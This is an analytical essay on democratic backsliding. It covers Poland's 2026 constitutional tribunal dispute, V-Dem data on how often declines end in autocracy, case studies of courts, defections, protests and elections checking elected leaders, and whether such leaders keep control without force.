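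The 2026 dispute over the Tribunal tested both positions. The coalition had at first left vacancies unfilled, but it began to fill them in March. New judges take an oath to the president, which Jaraczewski's *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026) describes as largely ceremonial. Nawrocki refused to receive it from judges the Sejm had elected, as Duda had in 2015. The European Commission backed parliament's right to make the appointments, according to Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026).

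On 30 October a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy, accusing them of obstructing its work, and took charge as the judge with the longest experience. Riot police kept the two men out, and Nawrocki went inside and clashed physically with Korwin-Piotrowska. Nawrocki and Święczkowski called the takeover a "coup d'état", according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026).

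Eight judges, all elected in 2026, met on 3 November and began disciplinary proceedings against Święczkowski. A valid meeting needs two-thirds of the Tribunal's judges, normally ten of fifteen, but they decided that eight were enough. Eight would be enough only if the Tribunal had no more than twelve judges, which would mean that at least three of the seven who stayed away could not be counted as judges. Żurek's prosecutors also asked for permission to arrest Święczkowski.

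PiS's charge that the government acts unlawfully has some force here. The judges' claim to their seats is much stronger than that of PiS's three disputed judges in 2015, because nobody else had been elected to those seats. Their authority to suspend the Tribunal's president and lower the quorum is far more doubtful. The government has also chosen at least one close political ally, Maciej Berek, a former minister under Tusk. The Sejm elected him in September, and by early October Nawrocki had not set a date for his oath, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026). PiS had put its own politicians on the Tribunal, and Święczkowski had run the national prosecution service under PiS's justice minister.

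Courts have so far given neither side a clear victory. The European Court of Human Rights' *European Court rejects request for interim measure* (2026) reports that seven judges unanimously refused to intervene for Święczkowski and his deputy. They found no imminent risk of irreparable harm but did not decide whether the suspensions were lawful. The next day, three chambers of Poland's Supreme Court held that the Tribunal's judgments are valid even if the government does not publish them (Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026)). The government does not recognise one of the three, the Extraordinary Review chamber, as a lawful court, although that chamber confirmed the 2023 election that brought Tusk to power.

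### The veto of November 2026

The Sejm passed the bill on judges' status on 22 October by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions (Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową. Reforma Żurka skazana na weto Karola Nawrockiego* (2026)). With the same number of deputies voting, overriding a veto would have taken 263 votes, 32 more than the bill received. The Senate approved the bill in November, but President Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November (Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026)). The veto leaves the judges in place, along with the Extraordinary Review chamber, which the bill would have abolished.

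Polish judges disagree about the president's veto. In Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some called it a catastrophe that would bring heavy fines, while others thought it had saved the courts from paralysis. The European Court of Human Rights had put similar complaints on hold until 23 November to give Poland time to pass a law. It has now resumed work on about 1,600 Polish cases, according to its *End of adjournment in Polish “rule-of-law” cases* (2026).

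The judicial council is considering asking the Tribunal, under its new leadership, to rule on the judges' status after the new year. Experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko marszałek Czarzasty. KRS szykuje swoje skargi do TK* (2026) doubt this can solve the problem without the president's signature. The next parliamentary election is due in autumn 2027, and President Nawrocki's term runs until 2030.

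## How often does the legal route end in autocracy, and how long does it last?

Since 1994, about four in five democracies that went through a large decline have become autocracies. Democracy later returned in roughly half of those, but few of the recoveries lasted. These figures include coups as well as lawful aggrandizement, and scholars disagree about how well expert ratings measure democratic decline.

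### How V-Dem scores a country

Nearly all the figures come from V-Dem. Its experts rate the countries they know on hundreds of indicators, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. According to V-Dem's steering committee, five or more people typically rate each indicator, so a large fall usually means that several of them independently judged that conditions had worsened. V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1 and gives an uncertainty range for each score.

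V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

V-Dem uses the electoral index to identify episodes of autocratization. An episode starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.1. It ends after five years without another such fall, or sooner if the score recovers by 0.03 in a single year. A country that loses 0.03 a year has lost 0.09 after three years, so its decline does not yet count. It crosses the threshold in the fourth year, and V-Dem then dates the episode back to the first. Counts for recent years therefore tend to rise as later data are added.

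An episode ends in breakdown if the country becomes a closed autocracy, holds an election as an electoral autocracy, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years.

These rules can miss part of the legal route, because a leader who captures the courts but leaves elections and the press alone will lower the liberal index without necessarily triggering an episode.

### The world at the end of 2025

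Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. They found 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. The 44 do not include Russia or Turkey, because their declines have ended in stable autocracy. A fall in the number of autocratizing countries therefore does not always mean that democracy is recovering.

Media censorship worsened in 32 of the 44 countries, making it the most common tactic. Repression of civil society groups worsened in 30, compared with 22 of 45 a year earlier. Election authorities lost independence in 25, and legislatures became less likely to investigate the executive in 20.

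No measure of judicial independence is among the twenty most common declines, although leaders in Hungary, Poland and Turkey all targeted the courts. One reason may be that the count includes military regimes and 16 countries that were already autocracies when their declines began. Many of them probably had few independent judges left to remove.

### Why the rates differ

Researchers have used this data to answer different questions. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) measured how often democracies survive an episode, and Nord and Lindberg (2025) updated the figure. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted the declines that countries soon reversed. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) checked whether recoveries lasted. Somer and McCoy looked only at gradual declines.

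| Study | Cases | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 finished episodes that began in democracies, 1900–2019 | Democracy broke down | 77% |
| Nord and Lindberg | 49 finished episodes that began in democracies, 1994–2023 | Democracy broke down | 82% |
| Nord and colleagues | 28 episodes that began in democracies and were still under way in 2025 | Democracy had already broken down | 54% |
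| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | 204 finished episodes in any kind of regime, 1900–2022 | Democratization soon followed | 48% |
| Nord and Lindberg | Breakdowns of democracy, 1994–2023 | Democracy returned | 54% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 21 returns to democracy since 1994 | The recovery lasted five years | About 10% |
| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries with gradual declines since 1990 | The country regained its original score | 16% |

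The breakdown rate among current episodes is lower mainly because many of them began recently. Of the 13 countries that were still democracies, eight had joined the list only that year or the year before.

The figure of four in five leaves out attempts that opponents stopped before the score had fallen by 0.1, so it does not give a newly elected leader's chance of success. Nord and Lindberg find that more than half of democracies have had no episode since 1994. Weak democracies also start close to 0.5, V-Dem's threshold for democracy on the electoral index. A country at 0.58 that loses 0.1 is no longer a democracy, while a country at 0.85 can lose 0.3 and remain one.

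### Do recoveries last?

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, and 93 percent of them brought the country back to roughly its earlier democracy score or higher. That earlier score was often low, because only 44 of the 98 declines began in democracies. Democracy broke down before the turnaround in 39 of these 44 cases, and almost all of them became democracies again.

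Many of the turnarounds have little to do with elected leaders who dismantle checks. Several occurred in European countries that regained democracy after Nazi occupation. Argentina had five turnarounds between 1930 and 1974, and each involved a military coup.

Bianchi and colleagues kept only the turnarounds that ended in democracy. They call such a recovery lasting if the electoral score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Most recoveries before 1994 lasted by this measure, but since then only those in Mali and Malawi have. Both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

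The reported success rate of 10.5 percent does not quite match the sample, since two out of 21 is 9.5 percent. Five of the 21 recoveries finished in 2022, too late to judge. Without them the rate is two out of 16, or 12.5 percent, still very low. However, a fall of just over 0.05 counts as a relapse, and that is only about half of what V-Dem requires for an episode. A country can relapse in this sense and remain a democracy.

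Part of their explanation is that new governments often want to keep the powers they inherit. In 2021, Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema defeated the president who had jailed him. His government began with reforms, such as legalising criticism of the president, but later obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. By the end of 2025 V-Dem again classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy, though a borderline one.

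Somer and McCoy use a stricter test for recovery, requiring a country to return to its full original score on the liberal index. Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka passed, but only Sri Lanka had stayed at that level for five years. Of the other 21 countries, nine were still declining, six had begun to recover and then slipped back, and six had started to recover only recently. Somer and McCoy counted Hungary among the nine just before its voters removed Orbán.

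Studies can differ even on a single country. Nord and colleagues, who use a newer release of the data, still place Poland below its 2015 level. Bianchi and colleagues treat Sri Lanka as a warning. Its voters elected Maithripala Sirisena in 2015 on a promise to limit the president's powers, but in 2018 he tried to replace the prime minister with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the authoritarian president he had defeated. The attempt failed, and Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year.

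### One hundred episodes

At the rates since 1994, 82 of every 100 episodes that begin in democracies end in breakdown. Democracy returns in 54 percent of those 82, or 44 episodes, and the other 38 remain autocracies. If about a tenth of the 44 recoveries last, 5 hold their recovered democracy score for five years and 39 slip back.

The chain gives only a range for how many of the 100 end up as autocracies, from 38 if all 39 relapses were mild to 77 if every one led to a new breakdown.

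It also rests on several assumptions:

- The 15 episodes since 1994 that had not finished by 2023 will turn out like the 49 that had.
- A relapse rate based on about twenty recoveries will hold for future ones, although Bianchi and colleagues chose their cases by slightly different rules from Nord and Lindberg's.
- The 18 democracies that survive are safe afterwards. In January 2025 Nord and Lindberg named the United States as a democracy that had withstood an episode, and a year later V-Dem placed it in a new one.
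- The 38 countries where democracy has not returned stay autocratic. V-Dem counts a turnaround only if it starts within five years of the end of the decline, so a later recovery would not appear in the 54 percent.

### The lawful route on its own

All the rates in the chain include coups. A successful coup usually ends democracy at once, so coups probably raise the breakdown rate. They may also raise the recovery rate, since some officers who promise elections do hold them.

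Somer and McCoy come closest to isolating gradual aggrandizement. They require a decline lasting at least five years and exclude any in which the liberal score fell by more than 0.084 in one year, the average fall after a coup. This limit excludes coups, but it would also exclude an elected leader who concentrates power quickly. The American score, for example, fell by 0.18 in 2025, more than twice the limit. Somer and McCoy do not report how many of their 25 countries became autocracies.

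Nord and colleagues' list of the ten largest current declines in democracy that followed a period of stability allows a rough estimate. Eight fit the pattern of an elected executive removing checks. The exceptions are Kuwait, where the emir suspended parliament, and Peru, where Congress has taken power from presidents. Of the eight, Hungary, India, Mexico and Serbia had become electoral autocracies by the end of 2025, while Argentina, Greece, Slovakia and the United States were still democracies.

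Half of these leaders had brought their countries below V-Dem's threshold for democracy. The declines in Hungary, India and Serbia began around 2009, and all three ended in breakdown. Of the five that began in 2019 or later, only Mexico's had done so. Time seems to matter a great deal, and the rate may rise as the newer cases age. But a list of the largest declines leaves out leaders who did less damage, so the rate among all leaders who try the legal route could be well below half.

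There is even less evidence on how long such regimes last. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues find that the average turnaround comes about five years after the decline begins, but that average includes short military regimes and wartime occupations. By V-Dem's classification, Hungary became an electoral autocracy in 2018, eight years before Orbán lost, while Serbia has been one since 2014 and India since 2017. These figures don't provide an average duration for lawful aggrandizement, because most of the regimes are still in place.

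### Is democracy declining as much as V-Dem reports?

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that expert ratings can settle the question. Experts may become more pessimistic and rate countries lower because the news is full of stories about backsliding. Little and Meng looked instead at facts anyone can check, such as how often governments lose elections and how states treat journalists. Levitsky and Way report Little and Meng's main result in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024). Governments began losing elections much more often in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the rate has stayed roughly flat since the late 1990s.

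Levitsky and Way agree that ratings are hard to check. For example, V-Dem's experts lowered Ukraine's rating after protesters toppled Viktor Yanukovych in 2014, even though he had jailed his main rivals and the new government held fairly free elections. People outside V-Dem cannot tell why the experts did so. Levitsky and Way also cite Daniel Treisman for the view that democracy had done unexpectedly well by the early 2000s, spreading to poor countries where social scientists would have predicted failure. On this view, some later breakdowns were to be expected.

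But their main complaint is about how V-Dem's reports present the data. The number of democracies fell only from 96 in 2017 to 90 in 2022, yet the reports emphasized averages weighted by population, which depend heavily on India. Weighting still makes a large difference. In the 2026 edition, the average level of democracy is back to its 1995 level when every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level when countries are weighted by population.

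Electoral turnover can also miss the start of backsliding. Many leaders who dismantle checks on their power first take office by defeating an incumbent, as Orbán did in 2010, so the country counts as a healthy democracy just as backsliding begins. It may then take years of lopsided elections for the measure to show a change.

In a commentary printed with the 2026 edition, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. Between 2024 and 2025 the world average on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They also find that over the past decade the quality of elections has held steady on average in countries that still hold them, while freedom of expression and association has declined. This fits Little and Meng's result fairly well. Governments may still be losing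 elections as often as before, even though critics have less freedom between elections.

### The American score

V-Dem's writing on the United States shows the same difference in tone. Nord and colleagues lead with a 24 percent fall in the liberal score in one year and call its speed unprecedented in modern history. The steering committee's statement gives the underlying numbers. The liberal score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, or 18 points on a 100-point scale, and the electoral index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, or 12 percent.

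The committee adds that the 2025 liberal score for the United States plausibly lies between 0.51 and 0.62, a range with about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. Even 0.62 would be 0.13 below the best estimate for 2024. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger drop than the American one.

Expert bias could explain part of the fall, since Levitsky and Way's critique applies most strongly to heavily publicised cases. But according to Nord and colleagues, Levitsky himself now describes the American government as a form of authoritarianism.

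V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on their judgment of the 2024 vote. Their ratings for 2026 will be the first to cover an election held during Donald Trump's second term.

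## What has stopped elected leaders from taking full control?

Elections have ended more of these attempts than any other check. Courts, defecting ministers, protesters and reluctant soldiers have stopped others, though several usually had to act at about the same time. Some outcomes were extremely close.

### Colombia: a court blocks a third term

President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia was popular, mainly because his security forces had driven back the FARC guerrillas. The constitution limited presidents to one term until Congress amended it in 2004, and Uribe won again in 2006. A court later convicted a congresswoman of taking a bribe for her vote on that amendment. Uribe's supporters then collected about four million signatures for a referendum on a third term, and Congress approved the referendum in September 2009.

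On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. The judges found that the signature campaign had spent about six times the legal limit and that Congress had rewritten the question after people signed it. They also held that a third term would break the constitution's basic design, because a president in office for twelve years could influence the choice of nearly everyone meant to check him.

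Uribe accepted the ruling the same day. He probably had little to gain from fighting it, since the election was three months away and several of his allies were waiting to run. One of them, his former defence minister Juan Manuel Santos, won easily in June.

*Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether courts act as a check. One study it cites, by Croissant and Lott, found that judicial independence makes backsliding less likely to begin but has no effect once it is under way. Boese and colleagues found that independent courts do constrain governments that are already backsliding. Colombia fits the second finding, but Uribe had not captured the court before it ruled on his right to run, whereas Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua had.

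### Moderate and extreme opposition

In *Resisting Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Laura Gamboa compares Colombia with Venezuela. Both countries had popular presidents who tried to weaken the checks on them, but only Hugo Chávez succeeded. Gamboa attributes much of the difference to the strategies their opponents used. Opponents who use moderate strategies try to block or slow particular measures through votes, lawsuits, lobbying or limited protest. Those who use extreme strategies try to drive the president out early or reject the institutions he controls, through coups, open-ended strikes or boycotts.

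Uribe's opponents were a minority in Congress and could not defeat the referendum bill. They slowed it with procedural objections and put its irregularities on record. The delay left little time to hold a referendum before the election, and the court later relied on some of those irregularities.

In Venezuela, much of the opposition backed a coup in April 2002 that removed Chávez for two days, and then a two-month strike at the state oil company. Chávez used these as grounds to purge the army and dismiss about 18,000 oil workers. By boycotting the 2005 election, the opposition gave up most of its remaining positions in the state.

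Gamboa's argument is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't fully separate the effect of tactics from the effect of institutions. Moderation may have worked in Colombia because there was an independent court to appeal to, while Chávez had already replaced Venezuela's constitution. Still, he did not fully control the courts in 2002. That August the supreme court refused to try officers accused of leading the coup, and his legislative majority did not enlarge it from 20 judges to 32 until 2004.

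### Sri Lanka: a minister changes sides

Mahinda Rajapaksa won a second term as Sri Lanka's president in 2010, soon after the army defeated the separatist Tamil Tigers. Parliament abolished the two-term limit that year and removed the chief justice in 2013. One of his brothers ran the defence ministry, another was minister for economic development, and a third was speaker of parliament.

In November 2014 Rajapaksa called a presidential election two years early. The next day Maithripala Sirisena, his health minister and the general secretary of his party, announced that he would run against him. The main opposition party stood aside for Sirisena, and in January 2015 he won with 51.3 percent of the vote to Rajapaksa's 47.6.

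Rajapaksa had helped cause the defection. Once he had abolished the term limit, ambitious colleagues could no longer expect him to step aside, and his relatives were ahead of them in line to succeed him. Sirisena won rural Sinhalese voters who distrusted the established opposition, and Tamils and Muslims supported him overwhelmingly.

Rajapaksa conceded before officials had finished counting the votes. Members of the new government alleged that he had first asked the heads of the army and police to help him stay in power, and that they had refused. He denied it, and no court has tested the claim.

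In April 2015 the same Sri Lankan parliament that had abolished the presidential term limit restored it and gave an independent council a role in appointing senior judges. In 2018 President Sirisena dissolved parliament while trying to install Rajapaksa as prime minister, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him.

### Israel: strikes, reservists and a one-vote ruling

Israel has a one-chamber parliament and no single written constitution. A simple majority can amend most of the Basic Laws that serve in its place, so the Supreme Court is the main legal restraint on a government. In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition, which held 64 of the 120 seats, announced plans to control the choice of judges and let parliament override the court. The government argued that judges had taken powers no voter had given them and had too much say in choosing their successors. Huge crowds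 protested against the plans every week.

On 25 March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a halt to the bills because the dispute was harming the army. The next day Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing Gallant. Protesters blocked Tel Aviv's main highway that night, and on 27 March the largest trade union federation called a general strike that grounded departing flights. Netanyahu suspended the bills that evening and later kept Gallant in his post. Reserve pilots had particular leverage because the air force depends on them to volunteer for more flying than the law requires, and they could stop volunteering without disobeying an order.

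The protests delayed the plan, but the government did not abandon it. In July it passed one part, which barred judges from striking down ministers' decisions as unreasonable, even though more than 1,100 air force reservists had threatened to stop serving if that part passed.

The Supreme Court annulled that law on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. Two judges in the majority had retired in October and could sign judgments for only three months after leaving. If the court had ruled two weeks later, the law would have survived by seven votes to six.

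The government complied. Israel had been at war since Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023, and Netanyahu had brought an opposition party into his cabinet on the understanding that divisive legislation would wait. But he had not abandoned the wider plan, and in March 2025 parliament passed a law that gave politicians more power over judicial appointments, starting with the next parliament.

### South Korea: a self-coup fails overnight

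On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned all political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission. The opposition controlled the Assembly and had cut his budget and impeached his officials. He accused it of working against the state. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and it does not let the president suspend the Assembly. It also requires him to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it.

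Yoon's opponents therefore knew they had to get at least 151 members into the chamber before the soldiers could stop them. Members climbed the perimeter fence, their staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds outside obstructed the troops. Officers controlling the airspace delayed the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain the flight. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag members out, and that he had not carried out the order.

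About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. He lifted it before dawn.

Removing Yoon took four months. The first impeachment vote failed because nearly all of his party walked out, leaving 195 members when impeachment needed 200 votes. A week later, after more protests, 204 members voted to impeach him, at least 12 of them from his party. The Constitutional Court had only six of its nine judges at the time, and removal required six votes, so one judge could have saved him. The acting president appointed two more on 31 December, and in April 2025 all eight voted to remove him. In their judgment, they credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

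The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

Yoon's declaration of martial law gave his opponents a single, unmistakable event to oppose, which a gradual decline does not. They still needed the soldiers to hesitate, because the 190 votes to lift martial law would have meant little if troops had cleared the chamber first.

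### Winning an unfair election

Most leaders who take the legal route avoid a confrontation like Yoon's, so opponents usually have to beat them at the polls. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), by Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes, found that elections were the most common way such leaders lost power. Corrales told Gultasli in *Prof. Corrales* that these leaders often rig elections heavily but still hold them, and that they try above all to convince opponents that winning is impossible.

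In the vast majority of the opposition victories Corrales studied, many more people registered and voted than before. Turnout also rose in Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026. Corrales argues that opposition groups more often split over strategy and candidates than unite against a shared enemy, contrary to the common view. He advises them to agree on one candidate for every post.

This advice comes mainly from cases where the opposition won. Turkey's main opposition parties united behind one candidate in 2023, in an election with turnout well above 80 percent, and still lost. Unity and high turnout probably improve an opposition's chances a good deal, but they don't guarantee a win.

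Impeachment has rarely worked. In a polarized country, the leader's supporters see any removal outside an election as cheating, and Corrales thinks Donald Trump came out of both his impeachments stronger. He names Yoon and Peru's Pedro Castillo as exceptions. Both had just attempted an open self-coup, which may be why enough legislators were willing to remove them. Corrales says doing nothing is risky too, since people may conclude that a president can break the law freely.

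Term limits sometimes work when other checks have failed, but as Corrales points out, they end an administration without restoring democracy. Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador considered ending the limit on his own presidency but left on time in 2024. His successor came from the same party, and V-Dem classed Mexico as an electoral autocracy a year later.

### Several pressures at once

In *What Halts Democratic Erosion?* (2021), Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann used V-Dem's data to find recent cases in which democracy had eroded substantially but survived, and studied three closely: Benin from 2007 to 2012, Ecuador from 2008 to 2010 and South Korea from 2008 to 2016. In each, legislators or judges, civil society, and rivals inside or outside the ruling party put pressure on the leader at the same time. Economic trouble or anger about corruption helped bring these pressures together.

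South Korea is the clearest example. In 2016 journalists revealed that a private friend of President Park Geun-hye had been influencing state business. Enormous weekly protests followed, dozens of deputies from Park's own party voted to impeach her, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

Laebens and Lührmann chose countries where democracy survived, so their study cannot show how often the same pressures fail. The relief was also temporary in Benin, where the president left office on schedule in 2016 but his successor, Patrice Talon, later shut the opposition out of elections.

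### Mistakes and luck

*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) pairs each of five democracies that survived an elected leader's attack with a similar country where the leader succeeded. Leaders in both groups used much the same tactics, often against the media, civil society and the courts. Where democracy survived, the leader had made a serious policy blunder or miscalculation that cost him his position. The successful leaders mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage, often by appealing to ethnic identity.

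A gamble often looks like a mistake only after it has failed. Yoon's declaration of martial law seems reckless now, but Kais Saied closed Tunisia's parliament in 2021 with the army's support and stayed in power. The two presidents took similar risks, but soldiers and legislators responded differently. Rajapaksa's early election might have looked shrewd if Sirisena had stayed loyal.

Luck also mattered. The Israeli ruling depended on two retired judges still being within their deadline to rule, and in Seoul the troops' helicopters were delayed by less than an hour, which helped legislators reach the chamber before the soldiers. But luck could help only because Israel still had an independent court and South Korea still had a legislature able to meet. In Turkey's 2023 election, by contrast, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won despite inflation and an earthquake, with the help of friendly broadcasters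 and compliant courts. Oppositions seem to need less luck where institutions are strong.

### The United States: courts and compliance

The outcome in the United States is still uncertain. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress and a 6–3 conservative majority on the Supreme Court. Kaufman still saw reasons to expect democracy to survive, because the states run elections and the country is rich. A study from the 1990s found that no democracy had failed above an average income equal to about $36,000 today, and the American figure is close to $90,000. Nobody has fully explained that pattern, though, so it may not hold.

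The Supreme Court has helped Trump more often than it has stopped him. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* counts 21 wins and 6 losses for his administration in emergency rulings, which decide whether a policy can go ahead while a lawsuit continues. In cases that received a full hearing in the term that ended in June 2026, it won two and lost three. The emergency figures may overstate the administration's success, because it chooses which of its defeats to appeal. The administration also lost on several important matters.

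| Dispute | Supreme Court's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping tariffs under a 1977 law | Struck them down | Trump imposed new tariffs under other laws |
| Ending citizenship by birth for some immigrants' children | Struck down Trump's order | The order never took effect |
| Sending the National Guard to Chicago | Kept the deployment blocked | Trump announced a withdrawal |
| Dismissing a governor of the central bank | Blocked it during the lawsuit | She kept her seat in the meantime |
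| Dismissing heads of independent agencies | Allowed it | Presidents may be able to control more than 20 agencies |
| Freezing $4 billion in foreign aid | Allowed it for the time being | The authority to spend the money expired days later |

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks the Supreme Court justices side with Trump when he advances long-standing conservative aims and resist him when he departs from them, as he did on tariffs. Ilya Shapiro of the conservative Manhattan Institute says that they are just reading the law as written, and that a president cannot take over Congress's powers. If Huq is right, the court will be a weak check on any expansion of presidential power that traditional conservatives support.

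Trump has generally not defied the Supreme Court openly, but his administration has found ways around unwelcome rulings. *Trump keeps losing in court* (Jouvenal, 2026) reports that the new tariffs covered about 60 countries. Builders also worked so fast on a White House ballroom, which the chief justice called "likely unlawful", that it should be finished before any court can stop it.

Officials have disobeyed lower courts much more often, especially in habeas cases, in which a detained person asks a judge to rule on whether the detention is lawful. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026) lists 300 immigration cases of this kind. By December the count had reached 1,444 (Pompilio, *1,444 Cases*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from finding older cases, and the total does not show what share of orders officials ignored.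 Outside these habeas cases, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Just Security, 2025, since updated) lists 34 cases in which judges raised concerns about noncompliance. A habeas case usually concerns one detainee, so disobeying the order attracts far less attention than defying the Supreme Court would.

### The United States: Congress and the midterms

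The Republican Congress did little to restrain Trump. Beauchamp (2026), in *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, writes that Congress approved almost all his nominees and let him take over much of its power over public spending. The White House twice used a "pocket rescission", which means asking Congress to cancel spending so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. Trump also dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud and abuse inside government departments.

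The administration says its changes make government more democratic. In a February 2025 executive order, Trump said that officials who wield executive power must answer to the elected president. Republicans make the same argument for letting him dismiss agency heads. It is a serious argument about unelected officials, but it does not justify withholding money, because the Constitution gives control of spending to Congress, which is also elected. The administration responds that the 1974 budget law permits pocket rescissions.

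Voters then ended his party's control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). CBS News estimated in *2026 midterm election live updates as Trump orders DOJ probe* that they also won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. Republican states had redrawn their districts to prevent such a defeat, but some of the new maps backfired because they spread Republican voters too thinly. North Carolina's map was meant to give Republicans 11 of the state's 14 seats, but a week after the vote Democrats looked likely to hold 10.

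That example comes from an interview with the political scientist Frances Lee in Sides and Lee (2026), *What the midterm showed about American democracy*. She had predicted a normal midterm and thinks she was, if anything, too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and Republicans lost about as many seats as past presidents' parties did when the president's approval was similarly low, below 40 percent.

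Shortly before the vote, Levitsky and Way (2026) argued in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* that the country had already crossed into competitive authoritarianism, because the administration was using the Justice Department and other agencies against critics, universities and the press. They expected an election to reverse this, but warned that an opposition victory would not prove that democracy had survived intact. Oppositions can win under competitive authoritarianism, so the midterms alone cannot settle the disagreement. Voters could plainly still punish the president's party, as Lee's evidence shows, but Levitsky and Way's charge is mainly about what officials did between elections.

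Luck also played a part. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, argues that high prices and the war with Iran drove away core parts of Trump's coalition, and that nobody should count on the same combination again. But about seven in ten voters told pollsters that Congress was not doing enough to check the president. Decentralized election administration also limited federal interference, and many lower courts resisted unlawful orders.

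Trump at first accepted the midterm results. Six days after the vote, he revived claims of fraud without giving details (AFP, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*, 2026). McFaul's *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026) predicts that any further attempt to undermine democratic institutions will fail. Beauchamp expects a different kind of danger in 2027.

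From January 2027, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, reject its budgets and block its nominees. They will not be able to override a veto or remove the president without Republican help, because both require 67 votes in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029.

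## Has any elected leader kept lasting control without force behind him?

Probably no elected leader has kept lasting control without force behind him. Several have governed for a decade or more with little open violence, but those who stayed in power after most voters turned against them needed police, soldiers or armed supporters. Singapore's ruling party is the best candidate for an exception. It has won every general election since 1959 and has rarely used violence, although it had many of its main opponents jailed without trial in 1963.

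### What counts as force

Unlawful violence is the easiest kind of force to recognise. The stormtroopers who tortured Social Democrats in 1933 broke German law, even though Hitler protected them from prosecution.

Selective prosecution can be lawful at every step, but it is still coercion, because opponents go to prison for acts that go unpunished when the government's allies commit them.

Emergency powers let the state detain people without the usual evidence or hearings. If a legislature approved those powers correctly, the detentions can be formally legal even when many of the detainees are innocent.

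If people believe that soldiers would fire on a crowd, no crowd gathers. The threat is never carried out, so there are no victims to count, and the country looks as calm as one whose people are content.

The phrase "without force" is ambiguous because ordinary law depends on force too, so in a literal sense no government rules without it. If a court fines an opposition newspaper for libel and the editor refuses to pay, bailiffs seize the printing presses, and police drag away any staff who block the door. Most editors pay long before that. Democracies enforce libel judgments in the same way.

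Each of those steps also needs people willing to carry it out. The bailiffs could stay at home, and the police could refuse the order. As long as enforcers are human, a ruler who works through the law relies on thousands of them choosing to obey. The more useful questions are therefore whether he had to coerce peaceful opponents and whether he would have lost office if his enforcers had refused.

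### Manipulation or coercion?

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern autocrats rule mainly by manipulating what the public knows. Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. Among these leaders, 62 percent of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s. Human rights monitoring improved over this period, which should have raised the recorded figures, so the real decline may be larger.

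In their model, the public wants a competent ruler, but only a small educated elite can observe competence directly. The ruler may censor the elite, buy its silence or broadcast propaganda, all of which takes money from public services. If the public decides that he is incompetent, it overthrows him. Open violence is risky because it damages his reputation for governing well. Manipulating information works best in moderately developed countries, where the elite is small enough to silence.

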